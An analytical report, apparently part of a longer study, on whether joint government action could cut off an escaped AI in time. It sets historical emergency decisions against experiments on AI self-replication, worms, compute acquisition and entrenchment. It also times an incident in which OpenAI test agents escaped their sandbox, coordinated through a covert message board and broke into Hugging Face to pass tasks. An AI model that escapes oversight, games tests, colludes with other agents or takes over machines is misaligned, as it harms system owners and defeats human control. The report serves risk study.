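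The Blueprint is not binding and sets no time limit for a joint decision. Its one deadline for help during an incident is that experts from the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve should be at work within 24 hours of a country's request. The networks do not yet have a common scale for how severe an incident is, and have until June 2027 to agree on one. Until they do, two countries could rate the same incident differently and lose time working out whether they disagree. The Council of the European Union also wants a shared set of secure communication tools settled by the end of 2027. Member states adopted the Blueprint 102 days after the Commission proposed it. *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes this as record speed.

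Intruders now move much faster than these deadlines. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine to another, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. These figures cover only the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw, and it sells protection against them. VulnCheck keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have exploited. It found that, for about 29% of the flaws it added in 2025, attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published.

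Public bodies have shortened some of their deadlines. In July 2025, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint servers, CISA gave federal agencies one day to deal with it. Most organizations are slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that the median time to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, was 32 days, and that owners had completely fixed only about 54% of them.

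At CrowdStrike's average pace, an intruder could move between machines about 50 times before a company's 24-hour warning under NIS2 was due. Most of those moves might stay inside that company's network, where it could shut the intruder out by itself, and NIS2 does not require it to file the warning first. The 24 hours matter more to other companies that may be hosting copies of the same program, because they might not start looking until they hear about it.

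## Emergencies in which many parties acted within hours or days

Governments have sometimes completed a large emergency measure in under 24 hours, the time NIS2 gives a company to send its first warning. Even one such case shows that joint action is not always slow. But in most of the fastest cases the parties did not have to agree with one another, so these cases are weaker evidence about joint decisions than they appear.

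| Measure | Who decided | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for all aircraft over the US to land, 11 Sept 2001 | One manager | 42 minutes after the second crash | 2.5 hours |
| Canada's handling of flights bound for the US, same day | One minister | Minutes after the US order | About 5 minutes to turn back those with enough fuel, hours to land the rest |
| NATO's invocation of Article 5, 12 Sept 2001 | 19 governments, unanimously | 1 day | 20 more days to confirm, 27 to the first joint operation |
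| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Each regulator separately | 19 hours (China) to about 85 hours (US) | Hours |
| Interest-rate cut, 8 Oct 2008 | Six central banks, each for itself | 23 days after Lehman Brothers failed | Mostly the same day |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | One cabinet secretary | Less than a day after Amazon's report | About 4.5 hours |

### Clearing the sky

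On 11 September 2001, a second hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 am. According to a timeline by the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, the agency's Boston centre stopped departures in its region one minute later. The ban widened in steps until it covered the whole country at 9:25. At 9:45, eight minutes after a third airliner hit the Pentagon, the FAA ordered every plane in the air to land at the nearest airport. More than 4,500 were flying, and by 12:15 pm no commercial or private flights remained over the 48 contiguous states.

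The people who gave these orders acted without waiting for their superiors. According to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff report, executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing a national ban on take-offs when the agency's Command Center imposed one. The center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, then gave the unprecedented order to land. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, reports that the center's actions that morning were ad hoc. The written advisory suspending air operations came at 11:06, 81 minutes after the order to land, according to Dwyre's *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

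Nobody had planned for such a shutdown, but controllers were already talking to the pilots by radio, and pilots were used to obeying them. The hijackers of United 93, the one hijacked plane still in the air, ignored the order.

Canada had to deal with about 500 flights on their way to North America, with one or two entering its airspace every minute. By law, only the transport minister, David Collenette, could issue emergency orders, and he was in a van between Montreal and Ottawa with two aides and three mobile phones. In *David Collenette on 9/11*, he recalls deciding without consulting the prime minister or his other colleagues. He halted departures at 10:00, according to Transport Canada, his former department. Air traffic controllers worked out which planes had enough fuel to return to Europe and turned some 270 of them around. Cader reports in *Four Days in September* that this took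 five minutes. The other 224 passenger flights, with more than 33,000 people on board, landed at airports across Canada.

The Canadians were better prepared than the Americans, though they had planned for other disasters. Transport Canada had a crisis centre designed for a west coast earthquake, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Airliners as Weapons* reports that the military applied an air traffic plan usually reserved for war. Collenette gives much of the credit to personal relationships built up over years, which fits Heidi Hardt's explanation of why some international organizations respond faster than others.

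The United States and Canada acted one after the other. The United States apparently did not ask for Canada's consent before closing US airspace, and Canada could then hardly refuse planes that would otherwise run out of fuel.

### A slower decision on the same morning

FAA officials handled the request for military help against United 93 very differently. The rules then required such a request to go through FAA headquarters to the Pentagon and the office of the secretary of defense. Headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. About two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter planes, and the Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. When the Command Center raised the matter with headquarters at 9:49, an official there did not know what to do and said everybody had just left the room.

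Nobody at headquarters ever made the request. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers had fought the hijackers. The FAA had projected that it would reach Washington at about 10:15, but permission to shoot down hijacked airliners did not reach the regional air defence command until 10:31.

Counting from 9:34, officials had 41 minutes to stop the plane, and the permission took 57. This comes close to a real case of officials losing the chance to act through delay alone, since nobody in the chain wanted the plane to reach Washington. But part of the delay arose because officials failed to pass on what they knew, and there was a shorter route than the full procedure. An hour earlier, the FAA's Boston centre had skipped the procedure and telephoned the air defence command directly about another hijacked plane. The general in charge told his colonel to launch the fighters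 and get permission later.

### Nineteen governments in a day

Under Article 5 of the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. On the evening of 12 September, the ambassadors of NATO's 19 members agreed that the article would apply if the attacks were found to have been directed from abroad. NATO decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the decision.

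It helped the NATO allies that Article 5 had existed since 1949, that their ambassadors worked in the same headquarters in Brussels, and that everyone had seen the attacks on television. The decision also committed them to little, because Article 5 leaves each member to choose what help to give. The decision included the word "if", so the governments could agree before they knew who was responsible. The United States presented its evidence on 2 October, and the allies then confirmed that the article applied. NATO radar planes began patrolling American skies on 9 October, two days after the United States had started bombing Afghanistan.

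Parties to a cut-off could use a similar condition, agreeing to close an AI's accounts if the developer confirms that the model is its own. In the invented case, if the six days of talks had started on day 10, alongside the four days of attribution, the order would have taken effect on day 18, four days sooner but still a day after the model reached the fifth company.

### Regulators who acted one after another

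On the morning of 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Each country can ban an aircraft from its own airspace, but regulators usually follow the one that certified it, which for the MAX was the FAA. About 19 hours after the crash, without waiting for the FAA, China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX within nine hours. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one on the afternoon of 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

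The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, grounded the MAX for 32 countries, including all the EU's members, from the evening of 12 March. It did so without a vote of ministers, because the member governments had given it that power years earlier. EU sanctions can take much longer, because the same governments still insist on unanimity for measures such as barring a Russian bank.

The response was slower when measured from the first crash. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and the United States grounded the type 135 days later. In the meantime, the FAA issued instructions for pilots, and an internal analysis that December estimated that the type could suffer some 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. Regulators could certainly have acted sooner, but they did not yet agree that it was necessary.

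### Six central banks

On 8 October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, the United Kingdom, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced interest-rate cuts at the same moment. Each could legally cut its own rate without the others' approval. They had practice working together, having lent one another currency since the previous December. Some of the new rates applied at once, and the European Central Bank's main rate followed a week later. However, a rate cut can take a year or more to have its full effect on an economy.

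The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed 23 days before the joint rate cut. Central banks spent much of that time deciding whether a cut was right, and the European Central Bank left its rate unchanged as late as 2 October. After it changed its mind, arranging the joint announcement took at most six days.

### The withdrawal of two AI models

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the only recorded case of a government cutting off leading AI models. A report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, prompted the order. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to explain how it had got around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's new models. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.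 At 1 pm Washington time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a source at the company told Axios.

The 90-minute deadline in the headline that Perez cites therefore came from a telephone call, and Anthropic let it pass. Anthropic acted on the written directive, which it received at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter. The government had never before used export controls this way against AI models.

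Anthropic then had to involve other companies. It posted its notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026). By 9:26 pm Amazon was telling its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, as Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows. Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, about four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The software company Notion, which had built the model into its product, announced at 11:04 pm that it had disabled the model, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

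The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the United States for having no clear, public process for such restrictions. The government has since drawn up a framework but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

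This was about as easy as a cut-off can be. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, it knew where its models were running, and the models did not resist. The order cut off users' access, but Anthropic kept the weights and the hardware to run the models. Stopping an escaped AI would mean taking away the machines it runs on, which might first have to be found. Even here, the execution lag was between three and a half and six hours for a willing developer, a cloud company and a business customer, acting on an order that named the models and left nothing to investigate.

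### Which would still have been fast under a unanimity rule

NATO's decision was unanimous and took a day. The six central banks also all agreed, but only because they went ahead without the Bank of Japan, which expressed its support on 8 October but left its already very low rate unchanged until 31 October, when it cut it. If the others had needed Japan to cut as well, they might have waited another 23 days, though Japan might have moved sooner if its vote had been holding up the others.

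Under a unanimity rule, the 737 MAX would have kept flying at least until the FAA agreed to ground it, about 85 hours after the crash, whereas China grounded it after about 19. An AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have less than twice as many after 19 hours and nearly twelve times as many after 85. The delay might well have been longer than 85 hours, because the FAA was under pressure by 13 March as almost the only regulator still allowing the aircraft to fly. It would not have faced that pressure if no country could have grounded the aircraft before the rest.

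The airspace closures would have depended on whether officials could reach one another. Cader reports that most of the phone batteries were dead by the time Collenette's van was half an hour from Ottawa. If each minister has a 5% chance of being out of reach when needed, the chance that at least one is out of reach is about 10% with two ministers and 75% with 27. A group that large would need deputies with the power to decide, or a rule that lets the others proceed.

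A rule requiring Anthropic's consent would have prevented the withdrawal of the AI models that Friday, because the company had already been refusing for hours.

### What the fast cases share, and how far to trust them

In most of these cases, someone either didn't need anyone else's permission to act or acted without it. The exception, NATO's declaration, committed its members to very little. As with the cyberattacks, the decision-makers could act before anyone had settled who or what was to blame. The FAA cleared the airspace without knowing who had sent the hijackers, and China grounded the MAX before investigators had found the cause of the crash. Both measures were reversible, but reversing such a measure can take far longer than ordering it. American airports began to reopen after two days, while the MAX did not carry American passengers again until December 2020.

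Most of what these parties acted on was also easy to locate, unlike hidden copies of an AI. Planes, for example, appear on radar, and airlines know where their aircraft are.

These cases were chosen because they were fast. Like the UN's embargo on Iraq and the EU's first sanctions packages of 2022, they show that willing parties can act quickly, but not how often governments do.

The objection does not apply to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which is included because it is the only case of its kind. Some of the other cases also include slow responses. On September 11, 2001, the FAA cleared US airspace in two and a half hours, but its headquarters could not decide within half an hour whether to ask for fighter planes. Seventeen years later, it let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

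## Tests and estimates of how fast an AI could copy itself, obtain compute and entrench itself

In the invented case, the escaped AI took three days to get copies running at four cloud companies. Researchers have timed some of these steps. In the best-known test, an AI took less than an hour to copy a model to another machine and start it there. Renting or stealing enough processors for many copies would probably take hours to weeks, and building new ones takes far longer. Nobody has measured how long an AI would need to entrench itself.

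### Moving the file

The time to move a model's weights is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s) moves it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

| Size of the weights | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
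| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 terabytes | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

The smallest of these files is a model that anyone can download, and the largest is a guess at the size of a leading commercial model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5 TB. Developers also store parameters at half a byte or two bytes each, so the real file could be half or twice as large.

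These are best cases, because a connection rarely has all its capacity free. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that developers can greatly slow the transfer by limiting how much data may leave their servers. Without such limits, a data centre's connection could move even a very large model within a day. An AI also has to get into the other machine and run the model there, and measuring how long that takes requires an experiment.

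### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 trials at Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks. In each trial, the researchers told an AI agent to break into a particular server, copy over a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, and start the copy. The trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers varied the model, the wording of the instruction and the server's weakness.

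Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 16 of 48 trials, or 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. Opus had no access to its own weights, so it installed a larger Qwen model instead. Both figures exclude trials in which the model refused the task. Excluding refusals suits a comparison of speeds, because that comparison concerns an AI that has already begun to act without permission.

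The researchers also started the 27-billion-parameter model once on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test, and by then anyone trying to shut the AI down would have had to act in four countries. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the AI crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region.

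The chain shows how fast a successful run can be, but most attempts would probably fail. If the model had a 33% chance of success at each step, about one attempt in 27 would complete all three. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The servers had different weaknesses, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the later copies were less capable.

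Success rates on the same task have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed 6%, Opus 4.5 managed 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its trials but produced only two working copies, because it usually failed to move the weights or get the model running. Those are ordinary software tasks, at which AI has improved a great deal. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best models at the end of 2026 would probably succeed more than 81% of the time.

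An earlier test, RepliBench (2025), examined the necessary skills separately: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying in place. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would meet it. Separate scores also overstate how well a model would do if it had to complete every step in sequence. A model with an 80% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 41% of the time.

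### What the critics object to

The main criticism of the Palisade study is that the servers were easy targets. Min notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers planted the security flaws and that real networks often have better protection. Air and colleagues add that each server had one simple weakness and no system for detecting intruders, and that the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. They expect that finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors would be the main bottleneck in practice, but they did not test this, so the 54-minute figure excludes what may be the longest step.

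Critics also doubt that an AI could copy itself unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Such traffic would stand out at a hospital or a law firm, where nobody normally moves files that large, but much less at a company that works with AI, where large transfers are routine. Companies that work with AI are also the ones with suitable processors. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intruder. At 50 minutes a step, an AI could make 288 consecutive attempts in that time.

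Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently copy itself because it needs too much hardware. He is probably right about ordinary servers. The processors in the Palisade study have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so just holding a 5-terabyte model would take at least 63 of them. But a cloud company rents out groups of that size, so whether his objection holds depends on how the AI gets its compute.

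The agents copied a model only because researchers told them to. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. These facts make an escape seem less likely, but they don't show how fast one would happen.

### Checking the figure of 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator that extends the laboratory results to a world with unlimited targets. In the simulation, Opus produces about 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder. The researchers call this an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

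Suppose every copy tries to make one more copy in each step and succeeds with probability p. The average number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + p per step. Twelve hours contain 14.4 steps of 50 minutes, so if every attempt succeeds, there will be 2^14.4, or about 21,600 copies. A success rate of 33% gives only about 60. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the success rate and the time per copy, which Air and colleagues report as 30 to 60 minutes.

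| Success rate per attempt | Copies after 12 hours at 30 minutes a step | At 50 minutes | At 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.8 million | 21,600 | 4,096 |
| 81% | 1.5 million | 5,100 | 1,200 |
| 33% | 940 | 60 | 31 |
| 6% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Palisade's number matches a calculation with an 81% success rate and 45-minute steps, which gives about 13,300 copies after twelve hours. This assumes that every copy succeeds as often as Opus did, but in the experiment Opus was installing a Qwen model that succeeded only 19% of the time. If one Opus keeps making Qwen copies at its own rate and those copies replicate at theirs, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to copy itself, and its weights are probably larger than Qwen's and harder to find hardware for.

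Search time matters even more. If each copy first needed a day to find a suitable machine, the original would still be the only copy after twelve hours.

### A slower result from a larger network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, led from the University of Toronto, that included some of that searching. The researchers released a worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, where it used an AI model to work out how to get into each one. They ran the experiment fifteen times, for seven days each. On average the worm spread to 20.4 machines, and it took about five days to reach half the network. At 81% success and 50 minutes a step, reaching half would have taken about four hours.

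The worm was slow because it needed hundreds of requests to the model to reason through each target. It also succeeded in only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine, so different copies kept returning to the difficult machines.

The number of machines grew by about three a day at first, rather than doubling at a steady rate, and then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Over the twelve-day coordination delay in the invented case, three a day would add about 40 machines, while daily doubling would add thousands. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would speed up on the whole internet, but the result is a reason not to assume doubling.

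A real company's network would probably slow the worm further. Every machine in the test had a planted weakness, none ran antivirus software, and the worm could reach all of them from anywhere. Guan and colleagues also gave it a shared pool of processors, which they admit may have made it faster than a worm that had to find its own. But they used a small model from 2025 and expect better models to spread sooner.

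Only five of the 33 machines in the network stood in for machines with AI processors. The other 28 could not have run the model themselves, so a worm on them would have to send its requests elsewhere. Infecting twenty machines therefore does not create twenty independent copies of an AI. Defenders who found the few machines with AI processors could leave the worm on the rest unable to do anything new.

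### Where the compute could come from

In 2024, METR, the evaluation group where Cotra works, used the term "rogue replication" for the danger of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. No model at the time could complete every step. OpenAI and Anthropic had both treated autonomous replication as a capability that might call for special safeguards, but Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer delays a release because of it, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter safeguards.

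Some ways for an AI to obtain compute are much faster than others. The times in this table for using the developer's own processors and for renting are rough judgements, because none of these experiments timed them.

| Source of compute | Probable time | What the AI has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's processors | Minutes to hours | Spare capacity |
| Stolen servers | Under an hour to several days each | Finding vulnerable machines with processors |
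| Rented servers | Hours for a few, days or weeks for many | Money, identity checks and approval |
| Cheap household devices | Days for each doubling | Very slow hardware |
| A new data centre | Months to years | Construction, power and chips |
| A new chip plant | Several years | Construction, machinery and skilled staff |

The developer's processors are the quickest for an AI to use, because its weights are already there. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a May 2026 METR study on whether AIs could start running without permission inside the companies that make them. It explains that a model might do this because more compute would help with almost any task, and companies train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find. In METR's tests, models routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. But the developer can cut off copies on its own servers without anyone's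 help.

### Renting

Money would not be much of an obstacle for a small model. Air and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model needs a single processor, which they estimate rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. They price two of the more powerful H100 processors at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, the 63 H100s needed to hold a 5 TB model would cost roughly $3,800 to $6,000 a day. Running the model would cost somewhat more, because it needs memory beyond what its weights take up.

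An AI that had to earn the money for its compute could grow only as fast as its profits allowed. Suppose one copy costs $36 a day to run. If each copy earns $72 a day, it can pay for itself and one more copy, and the population doubles daily. If each earns $40, doubling takes more than six days. Customers also need time to find the service, decide to buy it and pay. If they pay at the end of the month, the first income arrives after 30 days, which is longer than the entire invented case. An AI with stolen money could rent compute without waiting for customers to pay.

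AIs can also turn processor time into money by mining cryptocurrency, which needs no customers but uses processors that the AI's own copies could run on. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked with Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

Cloud companies also check who is renting. They ask for payment details, and the large ones often limit how many advanced processors a new customer can use until they approve a request for more. An honest customer can usually rent one processor the same day but may wait weeks for a thousand. The Palisade experiment did not measure this delay, because the researchers had rented all four machines beforehand. RepliBench tested whether models could obtain resources, but its success rates do not show how long a real company would take to accept a new customer.

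These checks make it slower for an AI to rent compute than to copy itself, and they require it to get past people. A salesperson who asks what a thousand processors are for can delay the AI without suspecting anything.

### Stealing, and making do with less

Suitable processors are common. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of which could each run the model used in their experiment. The 13,000 copies in Palisade's projection would need less than 0.1% of these. Nobody knows how many of them an AI could reach. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the worm full access to machines with real processors, and it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The test did not include breaking into the machines, or the chance that an owner who paid a lot for the processors would notice that they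 had slowed down.

A small enough AI could avoid data centres. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report tests at Anthropic of whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. They think such models may be months away from being able to do this, and expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If the copies doubled every three days, they would multiply 16-fold during a twelve-day delay.

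To test whether the hardware was good enough, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If an attack on one machine took 300 requests of 500 tokens each, the boxes would take about four and a half days to generate the text. A doubling time of days is therefore plausible, and one of hours would be surprising.

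In another test, an AI-driven worm had to spread through eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only freely available model to complete every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Nolan reports that smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic's researchers expected a small model to catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate.

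Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. The devices required no login, and the instructions told the AI to spread. The Dispute Index notes that the model directing the spread ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, so the test did not produce an AI without a central off switch. It does suggest how slow such an AI would be, and that the devices would limit its speed even if the software improved.

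### Building

Building new hardware takes much longer than renting or stealing it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the world's supply of AI hardware based on bottlenecks in the supply chain. So even in a scenario known for its fast AI progress, manufacturing limits how fast compute grows.

TSMC, which had decades of experience and help from the American government, began building its first chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had installed 100,000 processors in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory and bought finished chips. Both projects needed large workforces, deliveries and electricity. An AI that had to build its own hardware would still need people, as the forecasts of self-sufficiency assume.

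But an AI trying to get out of reach needs only enough existing hardware to keep running, so these building times matter little for the cut-off window.

### Entrenchment

No experiment measures how long an AI would take to entrench itself. Researchers would have to try to remove an AI while it tried to stay, and record when removal became impossible or impractical. In the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments, nobody tried to remove the AI. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. RepliBench tested an AI's skill at staying in place, but not whether a determined group of companies could remove it.

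Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes a warning that we are nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The Palisade study supports the weaker conclusion that an AI can quickly increase the number of places people would have to search to shut it down.

Hidden copies are the easiest form of entrenchment to estimate. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With 10 copies, there is a 10% chance that they miss at least one. With 100 copies the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. How soon an AI could have 100 copies depends on which experiment one trusts:

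| Assumed pace | Time to 100 copies |
|---|---|
| 81% success, 50 minutes a step | 6.5 hours |
| 33% success, 50 minutes a step | 13.5 hours |
| Doubling every three days | 20 days |
| Straight-line growth at the Toronto worm's early pace | 30 days |

The two shorter times assume an unlimited supply of known, undefended machines, so they are close to the fastest we could expect from the models in those tests. The longer times also come from simplified tests, though newer models might be faster.

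The assumption of independence also matters, because if all the copies behave alike, a single search method may find them all or miss them all. Stored copies are inactive files, so once investigators had stopped every running copy, they could take more time to look for the stored ones, as long as nobody else with a copy wanted to use it.

Scenarios of AI takeover, including Bostrom's and the story of Sable, usually assume that hiding works. An AI is then safe for as long as people remain unaware of it, so entrenchment can be almost immediate. That speed depends mostly on the assumption, because a single copy on one rented server is very easy to cut off if somebody notices it.

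In other scenarios, people come to depend on the AI's services, which would normally take much longer. A hospital that replaces its booking system has to choose a product, test it, sign a contract and train its staff, and it usually keeps the old system running for a while. An AI could write the software in an afternoon and still wait months for the hospital to adopt it. Several hundred small firms might sign up for a bookkeeping service within weeks, as in the invented case, but most of them could return to their old methods with some trouble.

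An AI that is already popular when it first disobeys would not need time to entrench itself, because its developer would have spent years winning customers who would suffer from a cut-off. There is little evidence about how much they would suffer. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, customers managed without one of them, Fable 5, for 19 days, but it was new and they could use other models. Cutting off a company's older models as well would be a harder test.

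Gaining human supporters also depends on how people respond. An AI can write to a million people in a day, but they have to read the messages, believe them and act. Some would act at once, especially for pay, and a handful of people with access to the right machines could matter more than a large movement. Building an organization that could protect the AI from several governments would take longer. It would need people willing to break the law, buildings for its servers, and a power supply that the authorities could not switch off.

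## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, timed step by step

Nobody tried to stop the AI in the copying experiments, but people at two companies had to in July 2026. AI agents under test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which let us compare the agents' speed with the people's. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice what its agents were doing, and then less than six hours to begin stopping them.

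### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

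Many of the tasks may be impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They reached the internet through an internal server that supplied all of them with software, and also used that server as a message board. Some of the agents then worked their way into Hugging Face's own machines, using login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online.

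The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | The agents | The people |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reach the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team notices at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the internal server | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overload the server | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the server offline |
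| 7 July | Start new test runs | OpenAI resumes testing with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reach the internet again | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face machine | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command there | |
| 12 July, early | Have administrative access across several groups of machines | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | Hugging Face has cut off their access |
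| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Break further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

### How fast the agents moved

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July did not last long. The earliest test runs examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with Redwood Research, began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet about three hours later. The rebuild had also erased the old message board, but agents set up a new one on the afternoon of 8 July.

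The agents took just over three days after regaining internet access to get the first secrets out of Hugging Face, and another eleven and a half hours to run their own command there. They then went from one machine to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together) in under 13 hours. The decisive step may have come earlier, when they used a stolen credential that opened several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts this at 22:43 on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command.

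The agents therefore spent most of their time finding a way in. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the four and a half days its timeline covers, and 44% of them were on Saturday 11 July, when fewer people were probably at work.

The attack also grew without any agent copying itself, by recruiting agents that were already running. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and that about 700 joined the attack, most within hours of the first success. The calculations of doubling time leave out this kind of growth, which can be very fast because it doesn't require moving weights or finding processors.

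### Where the people's time went

The intervals below overlap, because Hugging Face and OpenAI were each responding to a part of the same incident.

| Interval | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents back on the internet to OpenAI's alert, 8–19 July | 11.5 days | Detection at OpenAI |
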